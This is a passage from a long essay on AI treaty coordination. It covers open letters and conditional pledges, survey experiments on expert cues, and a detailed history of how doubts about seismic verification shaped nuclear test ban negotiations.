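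The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about other things could still sign it. Hendrycks explained that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. It would also have reduced the number of signatures. If each additional demand put off one in ten of the remaining supporters, a letter with ten demands would keep only about 35% of them. The pause letter had asked for a specific halt, named a model and set a length of time, and each of these gave some people a reason not to sign.

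The statement's brevity also limited what anyone could learn from the list of signatories. Once Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed, a government official could mention extinction without sounding like a crank, and could name three company heads who took it seriously. But the statement mentioned no pause, law or treaty. In terms of the stag hunt, it could change how dangerous people thought the race was, but it gave each company almost no evidence about whether its rivals would slow down if it did. Hendrycks said that the world would have to act together, but the signatories had not agreed to that.

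### What a list of names can hide

A short text can hide disagreement among the people who sign it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May statement, but wrote on his blog a few days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had been thinking of the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he regarded as serious problems that humanity would survive.

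Specific wording doesn't solve the problem entirely. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT interviewed early signatories of the pause letter, and Wired reported their findings in August 2023. Relatively few interviewees feared that AI would soon threaten humanity itself, and many had not believed that the six-month pause would happen. Those who doubted the pause sincerely expected coordination to fail, but they wanted it and signed anyway.

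Letters can also produce preference falsification. When someone's employer, supervisor and friends have all signed, a missing signature is conspicuous. In Granovetter's square, the person with threshold 99 joins only after everyone else has and may care little about the cause, yet looks as committed on the finished list as the person who started it. Preference falsification may therefore make a long list overstate support, just as it makes silence understate it. In Kuran's account of Eastern Europe, the people who hid their opposition also swelled the apparent support for the government.

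Even if every signature is sincere, the letter shows only that at least 30,000 people were willing to endorse a pause, not how many saw it and refused. A random survey can estimate the proportion of a profession that supports a pause, so it is better for finding out what the profession thinks, though the letter is better for helping members of the profession find one another.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

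Ordinary open letters require somebody to sign first. A conditional pledge removes that problem because it takes effect only once enough people have signed. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding website, works this way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target by a deadline.

A trusted organizer could use the same device with Granovetter's altered group. She would ask all 100 researchers, in confidence, how many others would have to sign with them, and then find the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. That group is all 100, since nobody needs more than 99 others. She would publish their names together, so it would not matter that nobody was willing to sign second. If 40 of them refused to sign under any circumstances and the other 60 needed at most 59 others, she would publish 60 names. If no group met its members' conditions, she would publish no names, and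 nobody would have taken a risk.

A high target gives signatories more protection but makes the pledge less likely to take effect. Campaigners for an AI treaty have chosen a high target. The website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book invites people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge.

Treaties often contain a similar condition. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only when at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialized countries to account for 55% of the industrialized world's emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not meet the emissions threshold until Russia ratified it in 2004. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when all 44 countries on a list have ratified it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is still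 not in force. An AI agreement could have the same problem, because its condition might have to include every leading company and country, which would give each a veto.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that people will do what they promised. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but only a minority of the signatories had moved five years later. A pledge to sign a statement is more likely to be kept, since the organizer can carry it out by publishing the names. If companies pledged to stop training larger models once their rivals had also pledged, each would still have to check that the others had stopped.

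Conditional pledges suit people who are pessimistic about an agreement but would like one. A researcher who thinks China will never accept limits can honestly promise to back a treaty if China does. If she is right about China, she won't have to act on the promise, and if she is wrong, she will have helped to show that the treaty has support.

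## Do expert doubts change what the public and politicians support?

The advocates' charge assumes that what AI researchers say in public changes what other people expect. This is hard to test from historical evidence, because opinion shifts for many reasons at once. A survey experiment is a better test. A pollster gives different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asks everyone the same question, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the messages. Political scientists use this method to study elite cues, which are statements by experts or leaders that other people use as a shortcut when forming their own views.

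### When experts can move opinion

Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments in a 2012 American survey of 2,000 people. Each dealt with a foreign-policy question on which at least some experts in both parties shared a view. A control group read only a short description of the issue. Three other groups also read the experts' recommendation, attributed to experts in general, to Democrats or to Republicans.

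The table gives results for five of the questions, with Democrats' answers before the slash and Republicans' after. Changes of less than 9 points could be due to chance.

| Expert position | Support in control group | Change, experts in general | Change, Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the International Criminal Court | 8% / 36% | +12 / +27 | +4 / +27 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | 13% / 8% | +23 / +16 | +12 / +20 |
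| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute system more | 19% / 13% | +16 / +23 | +4 / +34 |
| Intervene in Syria | 13% / 20% | +9 / +1 | +1 / +7 |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases | 58% / 18% | +1 / 0 | −11 / +11 |

Guisinger and Saunders attribute the pattern to what people already thought. When few people agree with the experts and the parties are not far apart, almost any expert can persuade the public. Once the parties have split, people listen mainly to their own side. On cap and trade, a Republican endorsement reduced support among Democrats as much as it raised it among Republicans. Syria was an exception, perhaps because voters in both parties were tired of war. The result for the court, the only treaty in the table, calls for some caution because Republicans in the control group supported the court much more than Democrats did, the reverse of what one would expect.

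By this account, researchers can still reach both parties on the speed of AI. In a YouGov poll (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. But worry about extinction is becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

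The same account suggests that experts' doubts could change opinion more than their encouragement. Most Americans already agree that AI should slow down, so an expert who says so has few people left to persuade. Arguing against a slowdown could have more effect, because Guisinger and Saunders found the largest effects where most people disagreed with the experts. But the experts in their study were recommending policies, and none said that a policy was desirable but would never happen, which is what pessimists about AI treaties usually say.

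### Changing beliefs without changing support

Experiments on climate change come closer to this, because participants learn what experts think is true and decide for themselves what to do about it. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read this and also that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis. A control group read an unrelated message.

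The results below compare the 97% message with the control. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column converts *d* to the share of the control group that an average reader of the message would outscore, assuming answers follow a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

| Outcome | *d* | Share of control group outscored |
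|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message clearly changed what participants thought scientists believed, slightly changed their own beliefs, and had no clear effect on what they wanted governments to do. Adding the 88% figure did not further change their worry or policy support. Participants were unusually well educated and already put the scientific consensus at 85% on average, so the message could correct only a modest error. Some American studies have found an effect on policy support, but a single statement about expert opinion seems to do little to change policy preferences on a subject people already know well.

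The experts in the 2012 survey had so much more influence because they recommended a specific policy, often on a subject that people had hardly considered. For example, 74% of Democrats in the control group had no opinion on the World Trade Organization question. Most people haven't thought about the terms of an AI treaty either, so they may be easier to influence on that than on climate change. But if forecasts work as the climate message did, a voter who wants a treaty and hears that most experts don't expect one will learn what experts expect and still want a treaty.

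### If other countries won't join

A few climate experiments have varied something close to feasibility. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements and found more support for those that included more countries. Tingley and Tomz (2014), however, found little support in the United States and 25 other countries for cutting emissions only if other countries did. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) ran experiments in the United States and China and concluded that other countries' failure to keep their commitments was unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris climate agreement.

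People apparently prefer a broad climate agreement but don't abandon a narrower one when other countries fall short. This counts against the idea that voters give up on a policy once they hear that foreigners won't cooperate. AI may be different, because a country that limits its AI alone might give a rival a military advantage, whereas one that cuts its emissions alone pays higher energy bills.

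*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an early experiment that tested messages about that rivalry on the American public. Most of the messages did little to change people's preferences, but a warning about the risks of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The warning did not noticeably increase support for cooperating with China. So the public, like the officials in the RAND example, may respond to the danger of racing even when its confidence in the rival stays the same.

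The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans expected somebody to build superhuman AI, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Many people must therefore hold both views, so expecting failure doesn't always destroy support. However, the institute campaigns for such limits, and because its survey was not an experiment, it can't show whether support would have been higher if people had thought a pause more likely to work.

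### Why a hawk's endorsement counts for more

US treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, not the public, and most senators know much less than the president about whether a rival will comply. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models how senators decide whom to trust. It uses a mathematical argument and four historical cases, so it has no survey sample or effect size.

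In the model, the president and a few specialist legislators know whether the rival will keep its word, but the legislator with the deciding vote doesn't. A dovish president may want to cut weapons even if the rival cheats, because the money would be useful elsewhere, so a dove's support for a treaty reveals little about the rival. A hawk would accept the cuts only if they were safe.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will comply. A hawk would endorse the treaty half the time if the rival is going to comply and 5% of the time if it is going to cheat. A dove would endorse it 95% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. By the ordinary rules of probability, the senator's estimate after hearing from one of them should be:

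| | After an endorsement | After opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 91% | 34% |
| Dove | 66% | 9% |

A hawk's endorsement of an agreement is more persuasive than a dove's. Kreps and colleagues study endorsements, but their reasoning can be extended to doubts, which would do more damage coming from a dove. If a chip company's lobbyist says that China would cheat on an AI treaty, a senator can discount it, because the lobbyist would probably say so anyway. The same statement is harder to dismiss from a safety researcher who badly wants a treaty. This supports the advocates' decision to direct their charge of self-fulfilling pessimism at their own colleagues. However, the researcher's doubts would carry this extra weight only if senators believed that the researcher knew something about China, and most AI researchers are not experts on China.

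Kreps and colleagues argue that doves can still get treaties ratified but have to concede more to do it. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for their arms agreements with Moscow. Barack Obama had to promise a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal to get the New START treaty through the Senate in 2010. Jimmy Carter was close to a similar bargain, trading higher defense spending for approval of SALT II, when a series of crises made the Soviet Union look too dangerous for a deal. Four treaties are a small sample, and the presidents differed in more than their party. But the cases suggest that an AI treaty would need the support of a few senators known for their distrust of China, and that those senators might want concessions in return.

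Voters had little influence on the New START vote. A Pew survey just before it found that a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A researcher's doubts may therefore matter more in a private briefing for a senator who specializes in the issue than in a newspaper.

### What holds politicians back?

Americans already view AI more negatively than positively, so lack of public concern is not the main obstacle in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wording and found this pattern in every one. In the most lopsided answers it quotes, from Pew, 52% of people were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an October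 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

Support for particular limits depends on the options and trade-offs in the question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found strong support for staying ahead when the question didn't mention a cost to safety. A politician could cite a poll to justify either stricter rules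 or staying ahead.

International rules have less public support than safety rules in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, about four times the effect of making it international. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese participants preferred national ones. The public in these two countries, which matter most to a treaty, wants AI regulated but not specifically by treaty.

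American leaders cite feasibility when they reject limits on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes Washington's objection to a global pause as the belief that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. These explanations fit the theory that doubt holds politicians back, but a leader who wanted to win the AI race regardless would also have reason to give them. Industry pressure or the low priority voters give AI could also explain the inaction. Politicians may also misjudge what their voters support, as Americans misjudge one another's support for climate policy.

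Researchers could separate these explanations by asking politicians whether they would support limits on AI if China agreed to the same limits under reliable inspection. Those who said yes would be held back at least partly by doubt, and those who still said no would have some other reason. The answers would be more credible if given in confidence, since a politician speaking publicly might use the condition to avoid taking a position.

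No AI study discussed so far has told members of the public that experts favor a treaty but expect it to fail, and then compared their support with that of people told only that experts favor it. A good experiment would attribute the forecast to a safety researcher in one group and an industry executive in another. It would also ask whether people would still donate, call their representative or vote on the issue, because pessimism could stop them from acting without changing their opinions. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of *d* = 0.1, and about 39,000 in each to detect one as small as the climate message's effect on support for public action.

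## What did expert doubts about verification do to the nuclear test ban?

For forty years scientists advised governments on how well a secret nuclear test could be detected, and the governments negotiated on the basis of that advice. Talks on banning all tests began in 1958. They led to a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground, where detection was hardest. A treaty against all tests followed in 1996 and is still not in force. Seismologists have since worked out what they could have detected at each stage, so we can now tell which doubts about verification were right.

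### A network of 170 posts

Public pressure for a ban grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The United States wanted an inspection system before signing anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed to the proposal.

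The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Its members agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would make tests in the air or the ocean easy to detect. A well-buried test gives off only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also cause, so seismologists had to detect each tremor and work out what had caused it. At the time, they had one method for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be upward, whereas an earthquake moves the ground up at some stations and down at others.

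Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Two American physicists calculated that it would take 650 stations to identify 90% of explosions as small as one kiloton. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of about 170 control posts, each with about ten seismometers. He expected this network to identify 90% of tremors as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated might number 20 a year and the Americans 100.

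The conference recommended Penney's network on August 21. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year, and after a last burst of tests that autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped.

### New data and a big hole

The last burst of testing included several underground explosions in Nevada, part of a series called Hardtack II. Their signals were weaker than the experts had expected, and the direction of the first ground movement was harder to read. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that Penney's network would reliably identify only tests above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, by the early 1970s the true number was clearly about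 zero.

Scientists at RAND raised another difficulty. Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, had suggested that they look for ways to hide an underground test. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the blast spreads over so much wall that the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of RAND calculated in 1959 that this could shrink the signal by a factor of as much as 300. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that, if so, the network would miss a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

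Teller opposed a ban and compared its enforcement to Prohibition, in which the bootlegger had "a great advantage" over the police. His best-known opponent was Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised Eisenhower. In early 1958 Bethe chaired a panel that found that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspectors, could detect explosions as small as one or two kilotons. Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating.

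Bethe agreed with Teller that cheating was possible. In a secret paper, *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe warned that burying a test might be the most effective way to conceal it. When scientists from the three powers met again in Geneva in late 1959, Bethe and Latter both presented the theory of the big hole. The two camps disagreed about whether a ban was worth some risk of cheating. Bethe's panel thought further testing by both sides would erode the American lead. Teller thought the United States should not give up the knowledge that tests provide, and he still thought so when he recorded *A ban on testing*, an interview about his life.

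Kreps and colleagues' reasoning about hawks and doves implies that Bethe's doubts should have counted for more in Washington than Teller's, because Bethe wanted the treaty. In Geneva, Bethe's doubts also revealed how little the Americans trusted the Soviets. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it. Bethe recalled that they seemed "stunned" at the implication that they might cheat on such a scale.

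The scientists at the 1959 meeting also disagreed about the Hardtack data. Seismologists measure a tremor by its magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one more unit means waves ten times as large. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the American scientists fitted the formula

magnitude = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*,

while the Soviet scientists left out some of the data and fitted

magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*.

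A one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 according to the Americans and 4.2 according to the Soviets. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as such an explosion, while the Soviets concluded that only 3,000 were. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no instructions telling the Americans to stress the difficulties, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

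Later formulas quoted by Richards and Zavales give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Nevada figure is between the two estimates, but explosions in Kazakhstan were easier to detect than even the Soviet delegates had argued.

### Seven inspections against three

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought was about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the next month, on condition that both sides also suspend smaller tests. By later formulas, that magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. Neither side realized how strict a limit the Soviets had accepted for what became their main test site.

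In the spring of 1960, Time reported that an agreement had seemed close when American experts told Congress that concealment was fast outstripping detection. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960), a report from that March, used small trials with chemical explosives to argue that a 20-kiloton bomb could go off unnoticed in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed. But politics interrupted the talks before the technical dispute was settled. On May 1 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit that might have produced a deal collapsed. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with a series it had plainly been preparing during the moratorium.

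The dispute then narrowed to how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. The United States had asked for 20 visits, and the Soviets had offered three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev thought that more than three would amount to spying. He withdrew the offer in late 1961, but in December 1962 he wrote to President Kennedy agreeing to two or three, according to the Arms Control Association. The Americans wanted eight to ten and later came down to seven. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The two sides also deadlocked over how many automatic seismic stations to place in the Soviet Union, with the Americans asking for seven and the Soviets offering three.

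By 1962 American experts expected only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. To estimate how much the difference mattered, suppose that there are 12, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognize a test site when they reach one.

| Secret tests among the 12 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
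|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 95% |

Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but even three would have made a series of secret tests a poor gamble. Inspectors would improve their odds of catching a test by choosing the most suspicious tremors rather than picking at random, but the risk of searching the wrong square mile would reduce those odds.

Neither leader treated the number of inspections as a purely scientific question. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position." Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and could not expect to get it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, testified against him. In April 1963 the Chiefs argued that the United States needed vigorous testing "in all environments" to achieve or maintain its superiority, an objection that could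 not be resolved with better seismometers.

In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on a full ban and within days agreed to prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on an extensive program of underground testing. Fallout declined sharply, but over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

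### The research the doubts paid for

Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had responded to the bad news of 1959 by asking a panel how to improve detection. In the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel suggested putting about 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian also urged the government to explain the big-hole theory fully in Geneva and to propose an agreement on experiments to test it.

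The panel's report led to Project Vela, a Defense Department research program. Before 1960 the government gave American seismology about $0.7 million a year, and Barth reports that the Defense Department increased this funding more than thirtyfold. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose earthquake records also helped geologists establish that the continents move.

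Some early results helped the case for a ban. Better data cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. Other results supported the doubters. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb called Gnome about 350 meters underground in New Mexico in December 1961, seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometers. Criteria that the Soviets had proposed would have classed an event that deep as an earthquake and ruled out inspecting it. The method the experts of 1958 had relied on also proved unreliable, because background vibration often hides the first movement of the ground.

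The replacement method distinguishes explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of seismic waves: P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong P waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Seismologists began publishing this finding in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s the United States could monitor a ban as well as it had wanted to in 1963. It could do so without Penney's network, which nobody ever built and would have worked about ten times better still.

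Doubts about the network therefore helped keep governments from building it, even though building it would have resolved those doubts. Pessimism about an AI treaty can likewise leave its inspection tools unbuilt. But the belief that seismology was too weak to police a test ban also brought in the money that made it stronger. To that extent, the belief was what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, a prediction that changes people's behavior in ways that make it false.

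Vela also tested Latter's theory with nuclear explosions. In 1964 scientists detonated Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb, in a Mississippi salt dome, where it left a cavity. Two years later they exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling, inside it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, reports that the cavity weakened slow vibrations by a factor of about 70. At 20 vibrations a second the factor was only about 7, so stations close enough to record rapid vibrations could overcome much of the concealment.

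Latter was right about the effect, but he had overestimated its size and practical importance. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that hiding a one-kiloton test in salt requires a cavity at least 25 meters in radius, and that the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. A five-kiloton test needs a radius of 43 meters. A bomb twenty times as powerful as Hiroshima's would need a cavity 330 meters across, about the height of the Eiffel Tower, and the builders would have to dispose of the salt without satellites detecting it. The office concluded that nobody could credibly hide a test above 10 kilotons this way. Tests of a few kilotons remained a problem, and seismologists could not yet be sure of identifying muffled tests below one or two kilotons.

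### How a legal test could look like a violation

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. They observed the limit from 1976, although the Senate took years to approve the treaty. Everyone could detect explosions of that size, so verification depended on how accurately seismologists could measure them.

Magnitude rises with yield roughly according to the formula

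magnitude = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

in which *a* depends on the rock. Hot, partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs P waves, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, by about 0.4. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without correcting for this will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. For a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the results would be:

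| Correction for the site | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (the full difference) | 150 kilotons |
| 0.2 (half of it) | 277 kilotons |
| None | 512 kilotons |

American officials had good reason to know about the problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh write in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987) that Defense Department research in the early 1970s had already shown the difference between the sites. In 1977 the government adopted a correction of 0.2, although the evidence then available pointed to at least 0.40 for the Kazakh site.

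van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that the Air Force's scientific reviewers chose the low figure out of caution, so that they would be relatively sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. That is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know whether the Soviets could be cheating. It becomes misleading if someone else then uses the inflated estimates as evidence that they are. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

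Officials also misused the ordinary error in the measurements. They told Congress that estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test that measured 150 kilotons might really be 300. With that margin, as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40, and it would be just as likely to measure more than 600. A 200-kiloton test would look legal more often, about one time in five if the errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But new weapons usually take several tests, and five 200-kiloton tests would all look legal only about once in 2,500 tries.

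The Office of Technology Assessment found that the best yield estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests were above the limit, though the number depended on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. The office concluded that the Soviets were observing the limit. Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, had also found no evidence of cheating.

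In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency nevertheless defended the accusation before Congress. He said the government considered a violation likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond a reasonable doubt. He was treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By the mid-1980s, when a large peace movement was campaigning against new nuclear weapons, some scientists were acting without waiting for their governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby so the scientists could measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The project disproved the common assumption that Moscow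 would never allow American instruments near its weapons tests.

In 1987, the White House rejected a proposal by members of Congress for a government network of 12 stations, even as it criticized seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a technique in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the blast crushes the cable. Technicians must install the cable in advance, so the method cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for policing a complete ban.

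Some officials liked the method because it could not police a full ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw the method's limitations as virtues. The more time negotiators spent on such techniques, he explained, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a full ban.

In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, apparently over the 150-kiloton limit. The high readings were within the method's normal error. The Soviet news agency TASS gleefully reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was under the limit. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic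 Yield Determinations*, very close to the measurements made at the site. They concluded that this supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. In 1990 the US government stopped calling violations "likely," and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

### The ban of 1996

The United States stopped testing in 1992, and four years later the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. It provides for a worldwide monitoring system with 170 seismic stations. It also allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve, but only once the treaty is in force.

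In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that Russia or China could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own aging weapons. Richard Lugar, a Republican who usually supported arms control, voted against it for both reasons. The Republican majority had also allowed little time for hearings and was reluctant to give President Clinton a victory, so it is unclear from the vote how many senators better seismology could have persuaded.

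A committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the objections in 2002. It found that a country could not confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons, even by muffling it. More than 20 of the treaty's monitoring stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although its yield was below one kiloton and the monitoring system was unfinished. A second National Academies report concluded in 2012 that monitoring had improved more than the first committee expected. It also found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing if it paid for the necessary work. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

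### Did doubt block the ban or provide cover?

Richards and Zavales support the view that mistaken doubts prevented a feasible agreement. They note that Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all seemed to favor a complete ban, and that seismology's poor reputation did much to prevent one. Van der Vink and Paine argue that in the 1980s the doubts were mainly a cover, because the agencies that judged whether the United States could verify a test ban opposed one. Both men had been involved in the dispute, van der Vink as director of the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine as an employee of the Natural Resources Defense Council. But Gaffney described the strategy himself, so their case does not depend on their word alone.

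The two explanations fit different periods. An honest doubter should change position when the evidence changes. American negotiators did so between 1960 and 1963, dropping the magnitude threshold and cutting the inspections they wanted from 20 to seven as Vela's results came in. In the 1980s, officials turned down the stations that could have supplied the data they said they lacked, and refused to publish yields the Soviets had given them.

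Even in 1963, better seismology might not have been enough to secure a full test ban. If American experts had known how few Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions, Kennedy could have defended three inspections much more easily. But the Joint Chiefs would still have wanted to test, and Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have accepted a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. By Biggs's test, the doubts about verification were self-fulfilling only if confidence would have produced the ban, and the evidence doesn't settle that. The doubts did make the American demands harder for Khrushchev to accept.

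The doubters were right about several things. The 1958 detection method did not work well, a cavity muffles an explosion, and the Soviets prepared to resume testing during a moratorium that nobody could inspect. Very small tests are still hard to detect. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had probably carried out tests with tiny nuclear yields, which distant seismometers could neither confirm nor rule out.

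Bethe's and Killian's conduct suggests how someone who wants an agreement can discuss its weaknesses. Bethe himself told the Soviets about the big hole, and Killian wanted experiments to find out how serious it was. Killian's panel proposed remedies along with a research budget, and Congress provided the money the panel had recommended for seismology.

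## What did the nuclear freeze campaign change?

The American peace movement of the early 1980s organized around the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two governments never adopted such a freeze, and many arms-control specialists had doubted that anyone could negotiate or verify one. Yet the campaign alarmed the White House, and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to destroy a class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to that treaty.

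### A demand designed to be popular

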